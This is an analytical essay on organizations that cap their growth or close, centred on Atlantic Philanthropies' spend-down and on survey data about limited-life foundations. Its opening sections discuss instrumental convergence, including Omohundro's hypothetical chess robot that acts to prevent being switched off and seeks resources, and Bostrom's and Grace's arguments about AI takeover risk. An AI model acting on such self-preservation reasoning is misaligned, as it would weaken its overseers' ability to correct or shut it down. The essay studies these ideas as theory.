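# Organizations that limit their growth or dissolve themselves

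## The claim that organizations expand, and what would count against it

Self-limitation means that an organization stops growing or closes because of its own decision or a rule built into it, while it could still continue. For example, a charitable foundation may give away its whole endowment and shut, or a campaign may disband once the law it wanted has passed. Legislatures sometimes create an agency with an expiry date, and the founders of a trust can word its deed so that the trustees may do only one thing.

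Organizations that limit their growth or dissolve themselves are of interest largely because they seem to contradict convergent expansion, the claim that organizations with very different goals all tend to seek more resources, wider scope and longer life. Economists developed versions of this claim by studying government offices. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) developed a similar claim, instrumental convergence, by asking what any goal-directed agent would find useful. The two claims rest on different reasons, so a case that counts against one may not count against the other.

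### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal.

Steve Omohundro (2007) stated an early form of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer who deliberately and successfully counteracts one has not refuted him.

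Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own standard, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent it. It also has a use for more space, time, energy and matter, since these help with chess as they do with nearly every other goal. The robot would behave this way without anyone programming in greed or a fear of death.

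The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often make success more likely if it is still around then, so it has a reason now to ensure its survival, even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this because it suggests an urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, although most have good instrumental reasons to do so.

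Bostrom's most dramatic prediction, the unlimited acquisition of resources, concerns a superintelligent agent that has no serious competitors and has technology that makes it easy to keep acquiring more. He wrote that an agent without such technology, or one whose competitors have similar powers, may find that getting more is not worth the resources it takes. Every actual organization is in that position. For foundations and government offices, the thesis therefore predicts only that, other things equal, more money and more time will usually look useful.

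A modest goal does not by itself remove the pressure to expand, though. Bostrom considered an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent never has a reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and checking uses up nothing it values. Similarly, a campaign that has won the law it wanted can always find reasons to keep operating in order to protect it.

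The wording of the thesis also allows for exceptions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note that resources are less helpful for some goals, such as doing nothing, which is why statements of the thesis refer to a "wide variety" of goals rather than all goals. They add that some critics accept a few of the subgoals and reject others. Researchers have tried to prove parts of the thesis as theorems, but critics dispute how widely these apply. Perhaps the review's more useful point, taken from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that what matters in the end is whether the subgoals serve the goals that real systems turn out to have. The thesis could be true of most possible goals and still tell us little about the goals of those systems.

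The same caution applies to organizations. Their founders choose their purposes, and some founders choose purposes that long life does not serve.

### The counterpart for organizations

Two economists made the best-known arguments that public offices grow and persist. William Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, modelled officials as maximizing their bureau's total budget, reasoning that salary, power, reputation and most other things they might value rise with it. Anthony Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, hypothesized that bureaus rarely die once established, and that as they age they take on more functions and shift from doing their job well to maintaining their own structure.

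Both arguments differ from instrumental convergence. Bostrom derives the reason to survive from the agent's goal, so the chess robot stays on because there is more chess to play, whereas Niskanen derives it from the interests of the people inside the bureau, whatever the bureau is for. He expected the main interest in keeping a bureau alive to come from the bureau itself and from those who supply its labour and materials, with little or no interest from the public it serves. The difference is clearest when an organization finishes its work. If it only pursued its goal, it would then have little reason to survive, apart from the endless checking Bostrom describes, but staff with salaries and careers have nearly as much reason to carry on as before.

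So an organization that closes after success is more surprising on the economists' account than on the philosophers'. Either it closed despite its members' interests, or its founders had arranged matters so that those interests had little influence.

The evidence on Niskanen's model is mixed, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), a blog post on his contribution, and any test of the model requires an assumption about how the body that pays for a bureau oversees it. Niskanen later allowed that officials may care about income and perks as well as the budget, and he recognized that some are zealots for whatever their bureau produces. The second change matters more here, because officials who mainly want the work done could accept the end of their bureau, which those who mainly want to keep their posts would resist.

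Downs's paper is a condensed list of hypotheses and offers no data for this one. The hypothesis covers only bureaus, which he defines as organizations with mostly full-time staff, output that is not valued in any market, and so many members that the top people know fewer than half of them personally. The Catholic Church and the University of California meet this definition, but a foundation with a dozen employees or a volunteer campaign does not. If small bodies like these turn out to close on purpose, that would be evidence against convergent expansion as a claim about all organizations, but not against Downs's hypothesis.

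### Corporations, governments and AI risk

Organizations are relevant to the debate about AI because they are the closest thing to a superhuman agent that anyone has observed. They pursue goals, command resources, and do things no individual could. If the case for fearing advanced AI rests on general features of powerful goal-directed agents, then we should also fear organizations with those features.

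Katja Grace (2022) raised this point as an objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The basic argument, as she set it out, is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, and that a set of such systems with bad goals could take control of the future. It also holds that their goals are likely to be bad for people, partly because most goals give an agent an incentive to control everything. She then replaced "AI system" with "corporation" and found that most of the argument still read naturally. Corporations act in a goal-directed way, their goals overlap only partly with human goals, and they seek power. They cause real trouble, but people and other organized groups have been able to keep it under control, at least for some definition of "under control". Grace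 concluded that the argument must be missing something, because it would also show that corporations are an existential threat.

Grace anticipated the obvious answers that corporations consist of human beings, who can rein them in, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to be that dangerous. She replied that the original argument should then include these points and explain why AI systems will differ in those respects. That demand seems fair, but it does not show that the explanation is hard to give, and the first answer looks strong, since a corporation cannot act without employees who may refuse, leak or resign. Grace still regarded existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, went through her objections point by point and argued that existing work already deals with them or that a slightly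 different version of the argument avoids them.

Another reply accepts the comparison between AI and organizations but objects to using corporations as the example. The governments of the United States and China are far larger and stronger than any company. If the greatest danger from AI would come from the most powerful systems, the proper comparison is with the most powerful organizations. Governments built stockpiles of nuclear weapons and apparently came close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their populations and brought disaster on them. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The record of governments therefore does not clearly vindicate the argument for AI risk, but it removes the reassurance that corporations seemed to offer.

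The reply may also explain why corporations seem restrained. Governments would not let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, and they may well hold back any company that threatened to become a rival. To that extent, the good behaviour of corporations reflects the strength of the state and is weak evidence of what they would do without one.

Grace's objection grants that corporations seek power but holds that others have contained them. A foundation that chooses to spend itself out of existence would show something else, that a capable organization need not seek indefinite survival in the first place. The two arguments can be confused because both use organizations to cast doubt on a worry about AI. Another remark in Grace's essay fits the foundation better, because it illustrates how a short-term goal gives little reason to accumulate resources. She says that a player whose main concern is to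 win the present chess game, with the clock running, would be foolish to go off and gather resources for improving at chess.

### Three tests for self-limitation

Downs wrote "rarely", Bostrom wrote "many", and Omohundro allowed for deliberate counteraction, so one closed foundation does not refute any of them. It refutes only the claim that every organization expands for as long as it can. To count against a tendency, cases have to be reasonably common or show which conditions stop the tendency. Organizations also often end for reasons that are consistent with convergent expansion, and three tests screen out those cases.

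An organization's end counts against the claim only if the organization could have continued, meaning it had the money, the legal right and the people to do so, or could have got them. Otherwise, its end is not evidence of what it would have done if it had a choice.

An organization's end counts against the theory of expansion only if the organization chose it or a rule set in advance required it. An organization that tries to survive and fails has behaved as the theory predicts.

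Finally, the organization's work, staff and assets must not simply have passed to a successor, meaning another organization that takes over any of these after the first has closed. Bostrom argued that a software agent that can copy itself or switch bodies need not care about any particular body, and that the continuity of its goals may be a key part of what survival means for it. Similarly, if the same people keep doing the same work with the same money under a new name, whatever the organization had instrumental reasons to preserve still exists.

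A bankrupt firm does not count against the claim that organizations expand, because it had run out of money and could not have continued. This is true even if its directors filed for bankruptcy themselves and nobody took over the business.

An agency abolished by its opponents fails this test, even though it had staff, a budget and work to do, because outsiders made the decision against its will. It would pass if the law that created it had also set its expiry date. The legislature would still have decided when the agency ended, but the limit would have been part of the agency's design from the start.

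A merger between charities is not evidence against the theory of convergent expansion, though of the failed counterexamples it is the one most easily mistaken for a real one. A charity may have been solvent, and its trustees may have voted freely to give up its separate existence. But its programmes, employees and funds continue inside the combined body, which is larger than either charity was before, and that is unsurprising if the theory is right.

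The successor test is a matter of degree and depends partly on the word "simply," because every foundation that spends its endowment hands its assets to somebody. Grants to hundreds of independent recipients disperse the money and end the donor's control over it, whereas a single transfer to a new foundation with the same board does neither. If an organization stops growing without closing, the equivalent question is whether its growth has moved to an affiliate with the same owners.

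### Four mechanisms

The cases that arguably pass these tests work in four main ways. An organization can spend its resource, paying out the money it depends on until none remains, as the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies did with its endowment. It can finish its goal, taking on an aim that it can complete and closing when it has done so. An agency, power or law can expire by default, ending on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. A trust or company can be legally confined by founding documents that restrict it to one task, which can limit its scope even while it continues to exist.

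## How Atlantic Philanthropies spent its endowment to zero

Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of the international retailer Duty Free Shoppers, gave almost all of his fortune to a foundation in Bermuda that was later named The Atlantic Philanthropies. It made its last grant commitments in 2016 and closed in September 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. In 2002 it had roughly $4 billion. A foundation that intends to be permanent typically pays out about 5% of its endowment a year, so Atlantic could have made grants of about $200 million a year indefinitely. Its trustees instead planned to give about twice that amount each year and then close the foundation.

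Atlantic's spend-down is unusually well documented, but mostly by Atlantic itself or by researchers it paid, so their reports of problems are more credible than their claims of success.

### From a private wish to a closing date

Feeney created the foundation in March 1982 with a gift of $5 million. In November 1984 he gave it his entire 38.75% stake in Duty Free Shoppers and other assets. The shares had never traded publicly, so estimates of the gift's value ranged from $500 million to $1 billion. When the foundation sold the shares in 1996, its endowment reached $3.5 billion.

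According to *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010), a history based on board minutes and dozens of interviews, Feeney's gift was irrevocable, but that did not limit how long the foundation could last. Fifteen years after the first gift, it still had no rules on how much to give away each year or for how long. In 1997 its first chief executive, the lawyer Harvey Dale, reminded the trustees that nothing required them to preserve the endowment. Feeney seldom explained what he wanted. He circulated Andrew Carnegie's 1889 essay "Wealth", which argues for giving money away during one's lifetime, and let his colleagues infer his wishes.

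Feeney was more explicit in October 1999, when he read the board a short prepared statement. He said that grants would come to nearly $400 million that year and that giving at that level would eventually exhaust the endowment. He proposed raising the figure to $450 million and asked the trustees to consider a life of 20 to 30 years for the foundation. They agreed in principle but took no formal action, and he did not ask for any. One trustee recalled that the board revered Feeney too much to oppose him, and that a resolution seemed almost unnecessary because the current rate of giving would use up the money anyway.

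John Healy, who succeeded Dale in 2001, disagreed. He saw from the figures that Atlantic was spending down its endowment, though nobody had decided that it should. He warned the board that employees could work out from the same figures that their jobs would disappear, and that grantees were entitled to know honestly how long their support would last. The trustees held a retreat at the end of January 2002 to settle the matter. Using projections from the chief investment officer, they set a lifetime of 15 to 18 years, with grants averaging $400 million a year until 2016 or slightly later. Feeney had proposed a longer life and a larger annual budget.

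Accounts differ on whether the board ever made this decision formally. Healy remembered that the trustees made it "with no formal resolution". A later instalment of the history, *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014), says the board "formally" declared the limit, and *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020), which Atlantic published in its last year, refers to an official decision in 2002. Healy seems to be right about the retreat, since the detailed chronology in the first history records no resolution there. But in March 2003, more than a year after the retreat, the board formally adopted a statement called "Legacy and Purpose", which announced that Atlantic would spend its total endowment and expected to do so over 12 to 15 years. This fits the recollection of Philip Coates, a later chief investment officer, who said in Philanthropy Management's *Achieving closure*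 (2012) that the limited life "was not crystallised until around 2003".

The kind of commitment matters more than its date. "Legacy and Purpose" was a policy, and a later board could presumably have replaced it. Reversal was unlikely because of Feeney's standing with the trustees and because outsiders knew of the plan, which the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in September 2002. The high rate of spending also helped, but it was less reliable than the trustees had assumed in 1999, as the arithmetic below shows.

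### Why the trustees wanted an end

Proscio sorts the trustees' objections to a permanent foundation into four groups. The first was a fear that future leaders would dilute or distort the mission. Feeney had chosen people he trusted and given them wide discretion without writing down precisely what the money was for, so nothing would bind their successors to his intentions once he was gone.

This reason complicates the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists both survival and keeping one's final goals as convergent instrumental goals, but Atlantic's trustees thought the two were in conflict, because the longer the foundation existed, the more likely it was to end up serving somebody else's purposes. They gave up survival to protect the foundation's goal. An agent that could be sure of keeping its goals would not face this choice, but a foundation cannot be sure that its future trustees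 will keep to its goals.

The trustees also believed permanent foundations grow sluggish. A foundation with an endowment doesn't have to raise money or answer to anyone, and once its donor has died it can settle into protecting its traditions and reputation. Dale called such foundations "sclerotic". Several trustees named institutions they thought proved the point, although Proscio observes that it is not hard to name old foundations that have avoided this. Carnegie's own charities still operate as permanent institutions.

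The third reason was that Feeney enjoyed seeing what his money achieved, as he had enjoyed building businesses. He said more than once that giving while alive was more fun than giving when dead. Some of the original staff and trustees also enjoyed seeing what the money achieved.

The most strategic reason for spending down was that a foundation willing to do so can make much larger grants now. One employee argued that a well-chosen project produces social benefits that lead to further benefits, and that if these compound faster than the endowment would have grown in the market, spending today does more good than investing for a century and spending then. Nobody at Atlantic could show that the benefits compounded that fast. A trustee admitted that no one had ever demonstrated that one big grant today is worth more than five smaller ones later. He thought spending down gave them an opportunity,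 which they might or might not use wisely.

None of these reasons depends on completing a task, and Atlantic closed with plenty of its work still to do. After the retreat it chose to work on disadvantaged children, ageing, public health, and human rights and reconciliation, and nobody expected to finish with any of them by 2016. One trustee said that picking only problems the foundation could literally solve in the time available would have been very boring and would have left few or no problems to choose from.

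### The arithmetic of spending down

Suppose that an endowment E earns a return r each year, and that the foundation pays out a fixed sum P at the end of each year. After one year it has E(1 + r) − P. After t years it has

P/r − (P/r − E)(1 + r)^t

Setting this to zero and solving for the time gives the number of years the money lasts:

T = −ln(1 − rE/P) / ln(1 + r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and rE is the return earned in the first year, so rE/P is the share of the first payout that investment income covers. If that share is below one, the foundation must sell some of its capital. It then earns a little less the following year and must sell more, so the decline speeds up. If the share is one or more, the formula has no solution and the endowment never runs out.

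The following figures are for an illustrative endowment of $4 billion and a payout of $400 million a year.

| Annual return | Years until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 2% | about 11 |
| 5.6% | about 15 |
| 8% | about 21 |
| 9% | about 27 |
| 10% | never |

Atlantic's planners assumed an annual return of 5.6%, which they regarded as modest. With these round numbers, the endowment would last close to the lower end of the range they chose. Feeney's 1999 proposal required higher returns. To support spending of $450 million a year for 20 to 30 years, $4 billion would have to earn between about 9.4% and 10.7% a year. At 11.25%, it would never run out.

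The limit therefore holds only while the payout exceeds the returns, and for a time Atlantic's payout did not. The portfolio returned 14.3% in 2006 and 14.8% in 2007. In 2007 the endowment stood at $4 billion, about what the *Wall Street Journal* had reported five years earlier, even though grants had risen sharply. The trustee who thought that the rate of giving made a formal decision unnecessary was assuming ordinary market returns. With a few more years like those two, a foundation that had fixed only its annual budget could have become permanent without intending to.

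Atlantic avoided this by fixing the date and adjusting the budget. Its managers used a spreadsheet to project the endowment's value from expected returns, promised grants and running costs. When the actual value strayed too far from the projection, they could raise or lower future grants to finish on time. Asked whether investments could do too well for a foundation that was spending out, Coates called it "a high-quality problem". In terms of the formula, Atlantic held T constant and solved for P, so higher returns allowed larger grants without changing the date. For a life of 15 years, a return of 10% on $4 billion supports payouts of about $526 million a year.

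The opposite risk was that the foundation might give its money away too slowly. At two board meetings in 2005, Feeney said it would be hard to give away $350 million a year and be confident that it would achieve much, and some trustees warned that missing the target would prolong the foundation's life. An organization required to spend all its money may not find enough good ways to do so. Feeney thought spending too fast was a lesser evil than spending too slowly.

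### Investing for a finite life

In 2002 Atlantic still invested like a permanent foundation, with much of its money in shares. Shares tend to earn more than safer assets over long periods but can fall sharply in a bad year. A permanent foundation needs only about 5% of its money each year, so it can wait for prices to recover. A foundation with 15 years left has less time to wait and needs far more cash each year. If prices fall, it has to sell shares at low prices to pay its grants, and it misses any recovery on the shares it has sold. Atlantic lost heavily when markets fell between 2000 and 2003, just as the trustees were setting the closing date.

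In June 2002 the chief investment officer warned that the endowment was shrinking fast enough to threaten the planned end date. Healy and several trustees urged the board not to shorten the foundation's life, because choosing, building and leaving a set of programmes would take close to 15 years. The board first responded by cutting grants temporarily rather than closing earlier. An organization that plans to close still has reason to survive until its closing date, and it will give up other things to do so.

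The safest investment policy would have been to buy government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, timed to mature as each year's grants fell due. But such bonds yielded only about 2% above inflation, while Atlantic expected close to 6% from its portfolio. In the illustrative case, with all figures adjusted for inflation, the endowment would last about 11 years at the lower return and nearly 16 at the higher one.

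In 2003 the board approved a shift towards hedge funds, whose managers aim to make money whether markets rise or fall, while keeping its existing private equity (stakes in companies that do not trade on an exchange). The board wanted to give up some of the gains of a rising market in exchange for smaller losses in a falling one. Towards the end of 2006 the investment committee approved the sale of all the remaining assets that moved with the market, a mixture of shares, bonds and commodities worth nearly $750 million. Some observers thought this premature because prices were still rising steeply.

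The crisis of 2007–2009 made the sale look prudent. Atlantic's endowment lost 16% from peak to trough, while many similar institutions lost twice as much and some lost more. The caution hadn't reduced returns much beforehand either, since the endowment returned 14.8% in 2007, when the main index of large American companies gained 5.5%. But this was only one crisis. Atlantic also couldn't turn its hedge fund and private equity investments into cash quickly, and the payments that private equity funds normally make to their investors slowed just when Atlantic needed them.

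Coates later told Philanthropy Management that the crisis had only brought the endowment back to its expected path, because strong returns had previously put it well above that path. But Atlantic's internal analysis at the beginning of 2009 showed the endowment below the original plan. It also showed a possible cash shortage within three or four years, because Atlantic was selling its most liquid assets first. In the worst case, Atlantic might be unable to pay grants it had already promised.

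The underlying weakness was that Atlantic had budgeted only for the grants it promised in a year, not the cash it paid out, and a promise might take up to five years to pay in full. By June 2009 it owed about $850 million on past promises. It then capped its yearly cash payments at just under $550 million in 2009, falling to $400 million by 2012. The endowment was still $2.2 billion in July 2012, of which $1.3 billion remained to be granted, according to ThinkAdvisor (2012).

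### Growth inside the plan

Atlantic's grant commitments stayed within their target in 2004 but exceeded it every year after that until the crisis. After a run of exceptional grants in 2005 alarmed the board, Healy and Coates presented projections that September. If Atlantic kept to its budget, it could continue as planned until the end of 2016 even if it earned nothing for the rest of 2005 and all of 2006, and a worse slump would bring that date forward by one year. If it overspent by $20 million a year for four years, the same two scenarios would bring the date forward by one year and two years respectively. They added that a dollar lost early does more damage than a dollar lost later, because it stops earning returns sooner. The board endorsed restraint, but commitments still exceeded their targets in 2006 and 2007, and did so by more than $100 million in 2008.

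Atlantic's overspending is better explained by Feeney's habit of seizing large opportunities when they appeared, and by strong investment returns in those years, than by the tendency to expand that economists such as Niskanen predicted. Atlantic became more active than it had planned to be, but each unplanned grant also brought its closure nearer. An organization trying to survive would have found reasons to hold money back.

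The growth of the staff fits the economists' account better. According to Lurie, Atlantic never had more than 82 employees before the decision to close, but it reached 100 within a few years and peaked at 124 in 2010. Proscio, writing that year, put the number at roughly 130. On either figure, eight years into its planned decline, Atlantic had about 50% more employees than its maximum before the decision. Some of this growth was deliberate, since the plan was to spend several years building up new programmes before a decade of steady grants. By March 2018 the staff had shrunk to about 21.

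Healy recalled that nobody on Atlantic's staff was bothered by the decision to close, although they should have resisted it if employees' interests keep organizations alive. He had feared that the decision would leave them anxious and less loyal. When he told them in early 2002 that the foundation was going out of business and that its programmes would change, he assumed the closure would upset them more, but he said they worried about the future of their programmes. A decade later, when the foundation planned its final grants, the only significant pushback again came from programme officers who wanted particular lines of work to continue or to receive more funding. They behaved like the officials in Niskanen's later work who care mainly about what their bureau produces.

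This evidence should be discounted somewhat, because a closure 15 years away threatens few people's careers, and several employees said they had never expected to stay that long. Employees outside the United States had more to lose because foundation jobs are scarce there. Atlantic also paid its staff generously to accept the closure. Severance rose with length of service, senior managers received at least a year's pay, and departing employees could apply for fellowships in which Atlantic covered most or all of their salary at another organization for up to a year. A government bureau or a poor charity may not be able to compensate its staff this way.

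Atlantic's planning for its closure stalled during a change of leadership. In 2005 Healy set up a Spend-Down Team to work out how the foundation's different functions would wind down together. The team reported to the board in December 2006, just as he was leaving, and the trustees decided to wait for his successor, Gara LaMarche. LaMarche took over in 2007 and began a new review of the programmes. The team soon stopped meeting, but more than two years later some employees still believed that it met every month and was about to announce decisions. In June 2008 LaMarche told the board that Atlantic had plans for its money and its key staff, but none for leaving the fields and countries where it worked.

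LaMarche's successor, Christopher Oechsli, arrived in mid-2011. Counting Dale, he was the fourth chief executive in ten years, and Lurie attributes the late planning partly to this turnover. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *2020 Hindsights*, a list of lessons from the foundation's history, acknowledges that there were sometimes tensions between the board and Feeney that might have been avoided. Feeney liked to make grants as an entrepreneur would, which was hard to reconcile with fixed programmes and budgets.

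Atlantic did not have a plan for its final grants until 2012, ten years after the retreat. By its own account, which Lurie reproduces, it had kept making grants into 2011 much as before, "sometimes acting as if it were a perpetual foundation". Grantees suffered some of the consequences. According to an internal memo of November 2008, 59 of 166 grantees depended on Atlantic for more than a third of their budgets, and the proportion was higher in Ireland and South Africa. Atlantic also rushed some of its last projects. A few months before the responsible programme officer was due to leave, one scheme to train Californian students for health care jobs brought together organizations that had never worked with one another. It ran into difficulties from the start.

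Atlantic originally planned to taper off its grants over the last few years. The board instead adopted a final round of large grants called Global Opportunity and Leverage, some of them to entirely new recipients. Proscio describes this as a crescendo replacing a diminuendo. *Finished, But Not Done* (Oechsli 2016) reports that Atlantic still completed its grant commitments in December 2016, the year the trustees had tentatively chosen at their retreat, despite a financial crisis, two changes of chief executive and years of overspending. The pressures to grow affected how much Atlantic did and how well it prepared to close, but they did not prevent it from closing.

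### "Shadow perpetuity" and what Atlantic left behind

The trustees disagreed about how much of Atlantic should pass to other organizations along with its money. In September 2007 Dale, by then a trustee, sent the investment committee a memo arguing that it was wrong to plan on converting everything to cash before Atlantic closed. He argued that Atlantic could hold assets that were harder to sell and more volatile but should earn more in the long run. It could then give whatever remained at the end to another foundation or a large grantee willing to keep those assets. He thought staff and programmes could likewise continue elsewhere.

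One trustee called this "shadow perpetuity", because the funds would last indefinitely after Atlantic closed. Others objected that most grantees could not manage a block of private equity, though a university such as Cornell might. A member of the investment committee considered offering such assets to another foundation, which would take over some of Atlantic's commitments and perhaps some of its staff, but expected legal obligations, uncertain asset values and high expenses.

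That imagined deal would have moved Atlantic's assets, work and people together into another institution, making it a full successor. If the trustees had agreed to it, Atlantic would be a poor example of self-limitation, even if it had formally closed. The committee discussed the idea several times without resolving it. Meanwhile, Atlantic kept managing its portfolio so that it would have cash available until the end, and in late 2009 it stopped adding to the investment that was hardest to sell.

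Atlantic also decided against endowing its grantees, though mainly because of the cost. According to the 2008 memo, $350 million, a full year's grants, would yield only $20 million a year for 30 years if the recipients earned 4% above inflation. The formula for how long an endowment lasts gives the same result.

Atlantic passed some of its work to new bodies before it closed, and Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) described it as anointing "a successor or two". In 2015 it created the Civic Participation Action Fund in Washington and the Social Change Initiative in Belfast, both led by former Atlantic directors, to continue work that might otherwise have struggled for money. Its largest legacy is the Atlantic Fellows, a group of seven linked programmes that train and support people working on health, inequality and related problems. The foundation committed nearly $700 million to them, its biggest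 commitment ever, according to Atlantic Fellows. Universities and other institutions in several countries host the programmes, and an Atlantic Institute housed with the Rhodes Trust in Oxford connects them. The Atlantic Philanthropies has counted more than 651 Fellows from 68 countries and describes them as continuing the work it started.

That is partly true, since the Fellows carry Atlantic's name and the two new organizations kept some of its senior people and their causes. But $700 million is less than a tenth of what Atlantic gave away, and the rest went to nearly 2,000 grantees with their own boards and purposes. The institutions that host the Fellows are just as independent. Judged by money and control, Atlantic did end. Whether its aims ended is harder to say, because the trustees closed the foundation partly to protect those aims and then spent heavily on people who would go on pursuing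 them. If survival means the continuity of goals, as Bostrom suggested it might for some agents, part of Atlantic was meant to survive.

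## How many foundations set an end date, and whether they keep it

Roughly one in ten American foundations plans to close, as Atlantic did. This estimate comes from surveys taken since the 1980s, which covered different kinds of foundations.

The most detailed study is Ostrower's *Limited Life Foundations* (2009). It uses a 2003 survey of 850 private foundations with paid staff, of which 70 planned a limited life, 650 planned to be permanent and 135 were undecided. (These add up to 855, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.) Atlantic paid for the study, but the survey came from an earlier project on what makes foundations effective, so Atlantic's interest in limited-life foundations probably didn't affect the count. Ostrower also cites two older surveys with similar results.

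Later surveys gave somewhat higher figures. *More Foundations Opt for Planned Lifespans and Spend-Down Strategies* (Dale, 2025) reports results for family foundations from the Foundation Center, a research organization, and the National Center for Family Philanthropy. *Foundations' Sunsetting* (Gopal, 2014) describes a survey of larger foundations by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP). Nonprofit Quarterly summarized an international survey by the consultancy Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors.

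| Survey | Foundations covered | Share with a planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 435, with and without staff | 10% |
| Ostrower, 2003 data | 850 with staff | 8% |
| Foundation Center, 2004 | 697 | 9% |
| Foundation Center, 2009 | nearly 1,100 family foundations | 12% |
| CEP, 2014 | 211 giving at least $5 million a year | 13% |
| Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, 2020 | 150 on four continents | at most 30% |
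| National Center for Family Philanthropy, 2025 | more than 500 family foundations | 13%, already spending down |

The percentages are not directly comparable, though they seem to rise over time. Family foundations may close for reasons that others don't have, such as children who take no interest in the donor's causes. Ostrower found that 11% of foundations with less than $10 million planned to close, against 6% or 7% of larger ones, so a survey that leaves out foundations without staff probably misses many that will close. The questions also differed, since a foundation can plan to close without having begun to spend down. The Rockefeller figure is only an upper limit, because 70% of the foundations in that survey were perpetual and some of the rest may have been undecided.

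The National Center found that the share of family foundations actively spending down rose from 9% to 13% in five years, which is the nearest thing to a trend. But if both of its surveys had about 500 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

Surveys of existing foundations also miss those that have already closed. Suppose donors create the same number of foundations every year for a century, and one in five is meant to last 25 years while the rest are permanent. At the end of the century, all the permanent foundations would still exist, but only those time-limited ones created in the last 25 years. A survey would find that about 6% planned to close, although 20% of donors had chosen an end date. The low percentages therefore understate how often donors make this choice. The Rockefeller survey found that almost half of newly established foundations had a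 time limit, compared with 20% a decade earlier. However, the whole sample was only 150 foundations, so there must have been few new ones.

The consultancy Bridgespan calculated that foundations planning to spend down held 24% of the assets of the 50 largest American foundations in 2010, up from 5% in 1960. Most of the 2010 share came from the Gates Foundation. Gopal repeated the calculation without it and got about 4%.

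The people who run large foundations mostly don't favour closing. In CEP's survey, only 17% of chief executives thought that closing could significantly or extremely increase a foundation's impact, and almost half thought it had no potential to do so. Niskanen's theory would predict this, since chief executives who recommend closure are recommending the end of their own jobs. But most of these executives led foundations designed to be permanent, and people who believe in permanent foundations may be more likely to take such jobs. Chief executives' opinions rarely settle the matter anyway. Among the 22 limited-life foundations whose heads Ostrower interviewed, the donor had made the decision in 15, and a child, a surviving spouse or a trustee from outside the family had made it in the other seven.

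### Why permanence is the default

Foundations in the United States usually last indefinitely unless someone decides otherwise. In *Perpetuity or Bust*, Mintz and Hagle attribute this to donors' wishes and perhaps to standard legal documents that gave founders few other options. Both work for the MacArthur Foundation but write in a personal capacity.

Before 1969, neither federal nor state law required foundations to pay out a minimum amount or limited how long they could exist. A tax law passed that year required them to distribute at least 6% of their assets annually, and Congress lowered the rate to 5% in 1976. During the debate on the 1969 law, Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting foundations to 25 years. The Senate voted this down, and Congress has not seriously considered such a limit since.

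Congress meant the compulsory payout rate to be low enough for a cautiously invested foundation to pay it and still keep up with inflation forever. Many boards now treat the minimum as their target. Mintz and Hagle cite a study by DeMarche Associates that gives boards with a long horizon a reason to do so. The study compared hypothetical foundations from 1950 to 1998. After 18 years, the foundation that paid out 5% a year was giving away more annually than the one that paid out 7%, and after 19 years it was also giving away more than the one that paid out 6%. The comparison does not account for any benefit from getting money to recipients sooner, which was the strategic case for Atlantic's plan.

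Because permanence is the default, the survival of most foundations is weak evidence that organizations seek to preserve themselves. A foundation may last only because its founder signed the usual documents and nobody raised the question again. Phil Buchanan, CEP's president, has complained that too many foundations "default to perpetuity." Ostrower contacted 22 foundations that had said in 2003 that they were undecided about whether to be permanent. A few years later, eight of them said that they planned to be permanent and could not recall ever being undecided.

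### Limits that outlast the donor

These surveys record plans, and none followed a large group of foundations to see which ones closed on time. Ostrower's interviews in 2007 and 2008 come closest. She interviewed 19 foundations that in 2003 had been planning to close, and all 19 apparently still planned to about five years later.

The closing dates changed more than the plans did. Some trustees had brought the closure forward because the people who had known the donor were growing old. One foundation decided to close early because it judged it had achieved its purpose. Another made no plans, ran short of time as its closing date approached, and obtained legal approval to extend it.

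A few trustees looked for ways to avoid closing. One argued that his board could comply with the wording of the donor's instruction by shutting the foundation and moving its assets into a new one controlled by the same family. At another foundation, trustees who worried about their grantees looked for a legal way around the closing clause but did not find one. So a written clause can restrain trustees who would prefer to continue, at least when the donor is no longer there to change it.

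Donors can also make their own limits hard to carry out. One donor required his foundation to close but set spending rules that would preserve most of its assets until the end, so it would have to give everything away in a single day. Its trustees planned to ask permission to change the rules.

Two well-known foundations closed after their donors died, under time limits the donors had set. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune from the retailer Sears, was an early opponent of permanent endowments. In 1928 he gave shares to the Rosenwald Fund on condition that its trustees spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline. The industrialist John M. Olin wanted his foundation to spend its money within about a generation of his death, while people who had known him could still run it. He died in 1982, and the foundation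 closed in 2005.

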